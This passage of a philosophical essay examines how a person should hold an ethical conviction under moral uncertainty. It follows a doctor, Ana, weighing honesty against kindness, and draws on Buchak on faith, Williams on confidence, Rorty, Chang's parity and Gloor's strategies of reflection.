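When her credence that honesty is good is 0.9, the adviser is worthless to her. Even if he told her that it wasn't good, her credence would fall only to 0.5, and committing would be no worse than doing nothing. At 0.7, his advice could change her decision for the better, so she should be willing to pay for it. Her colleague's disagreement therefore gives her a reason to inquire further, though not indefinitely.

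High stakes can justify inquiry even into views that someone thinks improbable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to spend on either preventing malaria or getting hens out of cages. She is 99 per cent sure that better conditions for hens have no value, but if they do, the money would do far more good spent on them. On MacAskill and colleagues' figures, she should be willing to spend about 27 per cent of her budget to find out for certain. That falls to 18.5 per cent if studying moral philosophy would give her the right answer nine times in ten, and to nothing if it would do so only seven times in ten. They suggest estimating this reliability with something like Hanson's test of how often one's views have changed before.

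It may be reasonable to stop looking for evidence and act on faith. In *Can it be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that faith in a claim requires ending the search for further evidence and acting as if the claim were true. It doesn't require believing the claim more strongly than the evidence supports. Ana could therefore have faith in honesty with a confidence of 0.9, without pretending to be certain. She would lack that faith if she insisted on one more study before opening the clinic.

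The statistician I. J. Good proved that if evidence is free and a person maximises expected utility, looking at the evidence before deciding never has a lower expected utility than deciding without it. This seems to count against faith. Buchak accepts that on this theory faith is rational only when evidence isn't free or delay has a downside. But she thinks people may reasonably care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than expected utility theory allows, and then even free evidence can be worth refusing.

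Suppose, for example, that Ana starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring makes her cautious because it lowers any probability between 0 and 1. At a credence of 0.9, the commitment is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20, or 6.2. She can also consult, for free, an adviser who is right eight times in ten. If he says that honesty isn't good, her credence will fall to 0.69, and by her cautious rule she will abandon the clinic. If she consults him and acts on his answer, she has a 0.72 chance of 10, a 0.26 chance of 0 and a 0.02 chance of −10. Consulting him is therefore worth −10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10, or about 4.8. Ana does better by not asking, because bad advice could make her abandon a value that was still more likely than not to be sound.

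This shows how refusing free evidence can be consistent, but it should make us uneasy. If Ana did hear the adviser, she would think it right to stop, so she is refusing to hear something she would treat as a good reason. The zealot also wants to stop his inquiry early. Buchak gives part of an answer in *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), a letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True. She explains that faith isn't rational without a high enough credence, and that nobody should manufacture one when the evidence doesn't support it. This excludes someone who is more confident than his evidence justifies, though he is the person least likely to notice that he is.

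Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence*, argues that faith also helps people finish long and risky projects they would otherwise abandon, because they keep their commitment when some evidence turns against it. Ana's first three patients at the clinic might all leave in tears. If she closed the clinic as soon as a bad month lowered her credence, she would never learn how the patients felt a year later. But she would need to decide beforehand how many bad years would be enough to close it, or her faith would keep it open whatever the evidence.

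### Confidence that no argument supplies

Even if Ana stops inquiring at the right time, she will have no proof, and she may wonder what will keep her steady. Williams's history of truthfulness gave her a way to respect her value without proving it, and his *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) offers a more general answer. He proposes that we think of ethical conviction as confidence, which a person has largely because of her upbringing, the institutions around her, and the way people in her society talk to each other. He doesn't think conviction can be a kind of certainty, because philosophy has no proof to offer. He also doesn't think it can be a decision, because being convinced of something partly involves finding that it has come to you, whether you chose it or not.

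Moore explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that Williams thinks philosophy can help people understand themselves if they already have some ethical guidance, but can't supply a theory to guide them. Altham (1995), in *Reflection and confidence*, says Williams's most startling claim is that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. If everyone in a village can tell which acts are dishonourable, Williams would allow that they know a certain betrayal was dishonourable. But they might then start to ask whether they should judge people by honour at all, and some might stop using the word. Those villagers would have lost the concept they needed to know that the betrayal was dishonourable, without having discovered that it was honourable.

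The same could happen to Ana's concept of honesty. If she comes to see "deceiving" and "sparing" as two labels for one act, she may no longer be able to see the lie as a betrayal. Williams hoped for a confidence that could survive reflection. He didn't conclude that people should avoid reflecting, and he thought that those who had begun couldn't simply go back.

The obvious objection is that a society can produce confidence in anything. The colleague's old hospital may have had excellent morale and a shared contempt for doctors who upset people. Williams could reply that confidence isn't the only good and that other goods can matter more. If the hospital kept its doctors confident by never letting them hear from patients who had discovered the lies, their confidence depended on ignorance. Ana can check whether her own confidence would survive hearing what nobody on her ward mentions. But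 honest people in different hospitals could pass this test and remain confident of different things, so passing it doesn't show that honesty points to what is objectively good.

### Standing for what you can't prove

Isaiah Berlin thought we should stand by our convictions even without a guarantee that they are valid for all time. At the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote that a civilised person differs from a barbarian in realising the "relative validity" of their convictions and still standing for them "unflinchingly". Berlin believed that real goods such as liberty and equality conflict and that no formula ranks them permanently. He thought it immature to let the wish for a permanent guarantee decide how we act.

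The philosopher Michael Sandel asked why anyone should stand unflinchingly for a conviction that is only relatively valid. Richard Rorty defended Berlin against this objection in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). "Only relatively valid" sounds like a defect because it suggests that other convictions are absolutely valid, meaning that we could justify them to everyone, whatever their upbringing and interests. Rorty thinks only platitudes can be justified to everyone. If he is right, Ana's inability to convince everybody doesn't make honesty worse than any other value someone might stand for.

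This is a good answer to someone who would drop a value merely because others reject it. It is less helpful on whether to stand by a value "unflinchingly". A person who goes to prison for a conviction bears the consequences herself, but when Ana stands by honesty, a frightened patient may suffer for it. If she has a credence of 0.3 that his welfare is all that matters, she should probably hesitate a little and look for the gentlest way to tell the truth.

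Rorty goes further than Berlin. He says that everyone has a "final vocabulary", the words, such as "honest" and "kind", that they use to justify their lives and can defend only by using them again. An ironist, in his sense, keeps doubting her final vocabulary because other people's vocabularies have impressed her. She realises that no argument made in her own vocabulary can remove these doubts, and she doesn't think that it is closer to reality than theirs. Rorty's ideal citizen is an ironist who is also a liberal, by which he means someone who thinks that cruelty is the worst thing people do.

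If Ana thought "honest" was just a word her teachers happened to give her, would she still refuse the son? Rorty answers that people don't usually stick together, or make sacrifices for each other, because of a philosophical theory. He thinks noticing other people's pain and humiliation matters more. Many people predicted that liberal societies would fall apart when their citizens stopped believing in heaven, but he thinks those societies grew stronger. He also treats irony as a private matter, and admits that he can't imagine a society bringing up its children to doubt their upbringing all the time.

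That admission is a large concession, because it suggests that an ironist's conviction depends on habits she acquired before she became one. If Ana accepted Rorty's view, she would also have to give up her credence of 0.7 that honesty really is good, because an ironist no longer thinks her vocabulary could be right in that way. She could still refuse to lie, but she couldn't think that she sees something her colleague has missed.

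### Making a reason by committing

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that commitment can sometimes create a reason that wasn't there before. Her view depends on a relation she calls parity. Rabinowicz (2009) explains it in *Values Compared* using her example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems to be the better artist, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since a Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem would be slightly better than the real one, yet still not better than Michelangelo. Chang concludes that the two are still comparable, and that they are "on a par".

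Suppose that a life of strict honesty and a life of tactful kindness are on a par for Ana. She can't find the better one by thinking harder, because her reasons don't favor either. On Chang's view, she can commit to honesty and so give herself an extra reason to live by it. Parents do something like this when they commit to a particular child, as do people who choose between two good careers and then become the kind of person for whom the chosen career is right.

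Rabinowicz doubts that Chang's arguments establish parity. It may instead be vague which artist is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Chang replies that vagueness can't explain these cases, because we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation or a coin toss, but it would be strange to settle a choice between two lives that way. This is a reason to take parity seriously, though the choice between lives may feel different only because it matters more.

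Another worry is that commitment would let people create reasons at will. Taylor objected to Sartre that if a choice made a claim binding, the person could cancel it by choosing again. Ana can withdraw her commitment, as a person can leave a marriage, but someone who withdraws at the first awkward conversation was probably never committed. The zealot might also hope to justify himself by committing more strongly. Chang replies that commitment can add a reason only where the other reasons haven't already decided the matter, and there are decisive reasons against burning people.

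Rabinowicz favours an analysis on which two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If honesty and kindness are on a par, Ana may commit to honesty and her colleague to kindness without either making a mistake. Chang's view therefore gives Ana a reason that is fully hers, but she must then give up the claim that her colleague should share it.

### Guarding a value or leaving it open

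People can commit to a view too early. In a series of essays that includes *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, Lukas Gloor distinguishes two strategies of moral reflection. A person with a conservative strategy guards some of her opinions against change, and Gloor calls these opinions convictions. With an open-minded strategy, she tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view or forming convictions yet. Most people fall somewhere in between. For example, someone may guard her belief in honesty while keeping an open mind about eating meat.

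Neither strategy is always better. If Ana has never met a patient who was glad of a lie, or read a serious defence of one, she doesn't yet know the alternatives and should stay open-minded. But reflection reaches a result only if the person eventually settles on a view. If realism is true, the right time to settle is when she can see the answer. Gloor thinks that realism is probably false and that people partly discover their values and partly create them. If so, there is no ideal time to settle, and Ana might reach different values depending on which books she read first.

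Gloor compares moral views to mountains. Someone who sees one mountain through clear air has good reason to be a realist. Someone who sees several has good reason to think more than one view is defensible, and someone who sees only fog should keep looking. If Ana sees several mountains and isn't drawn to any, she loses nothing by looking further, and she may find that they are foothills of a single peak. But if she is already climbing one, returning to a fully open mind would mean giving up something she cares about, perhaps for nothing. Gloor adds that some fog always remains, so even a committed person has some reason to keep looking.

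A realist can object that Gloor makes conviction too easy to defend. If there is a single peak, a person who is happily climbing something else is mistaken, however much she enjoys the climb. Gloor answers that the pull of further reflection should depend on how likely she thinks it is that a single peak exists. Ana's credence in realism is about 0.6, so for her that pull is fairly strong. She can still act to protect honesty while treating its value as an open question when she reflects.

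One way to fail at this is to become dogmatic, so that nothing would count against one's value. Ana should be able to say what would lower her credence, such as finding that most patients who heard the truth wished a year later that they hadn't, including those she expected to be grateful. If she can't think of anything, or if she explains away each unhappy patient as someone who wasn't ready for the truth, her conviction no longer depends on what honesty does or is. It is also a bad sign if she can't state her colleague's case in words he would accept, or if the burden of her principles always falls on other people.

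Doubt has become excessive when every temptation reopens the question. The junior doctor who gives in to families doubts honesty only when someone is crying, never when the scan is clear, and he goes over the same arguments each time, though he may call this open-mindedness. He would feel this doubt whether or not honesty was good, so it is no evidence against honesty. A small error could also mislead him. In Ana's calculation, the answer changed once the lie's worth on the welfare view rose from 20 to just over 23, and anyone could make an error of that size while a son was pleading with them.

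It therefore makes sense for Ana to choose when to reconsider. She might review her practice every January with her colleague, and sooner if something happens that she would have thought unlikely. Between reviews, she can promise the son that she will think about what he has said, and still answer his father's questions truthfully that afternoon.
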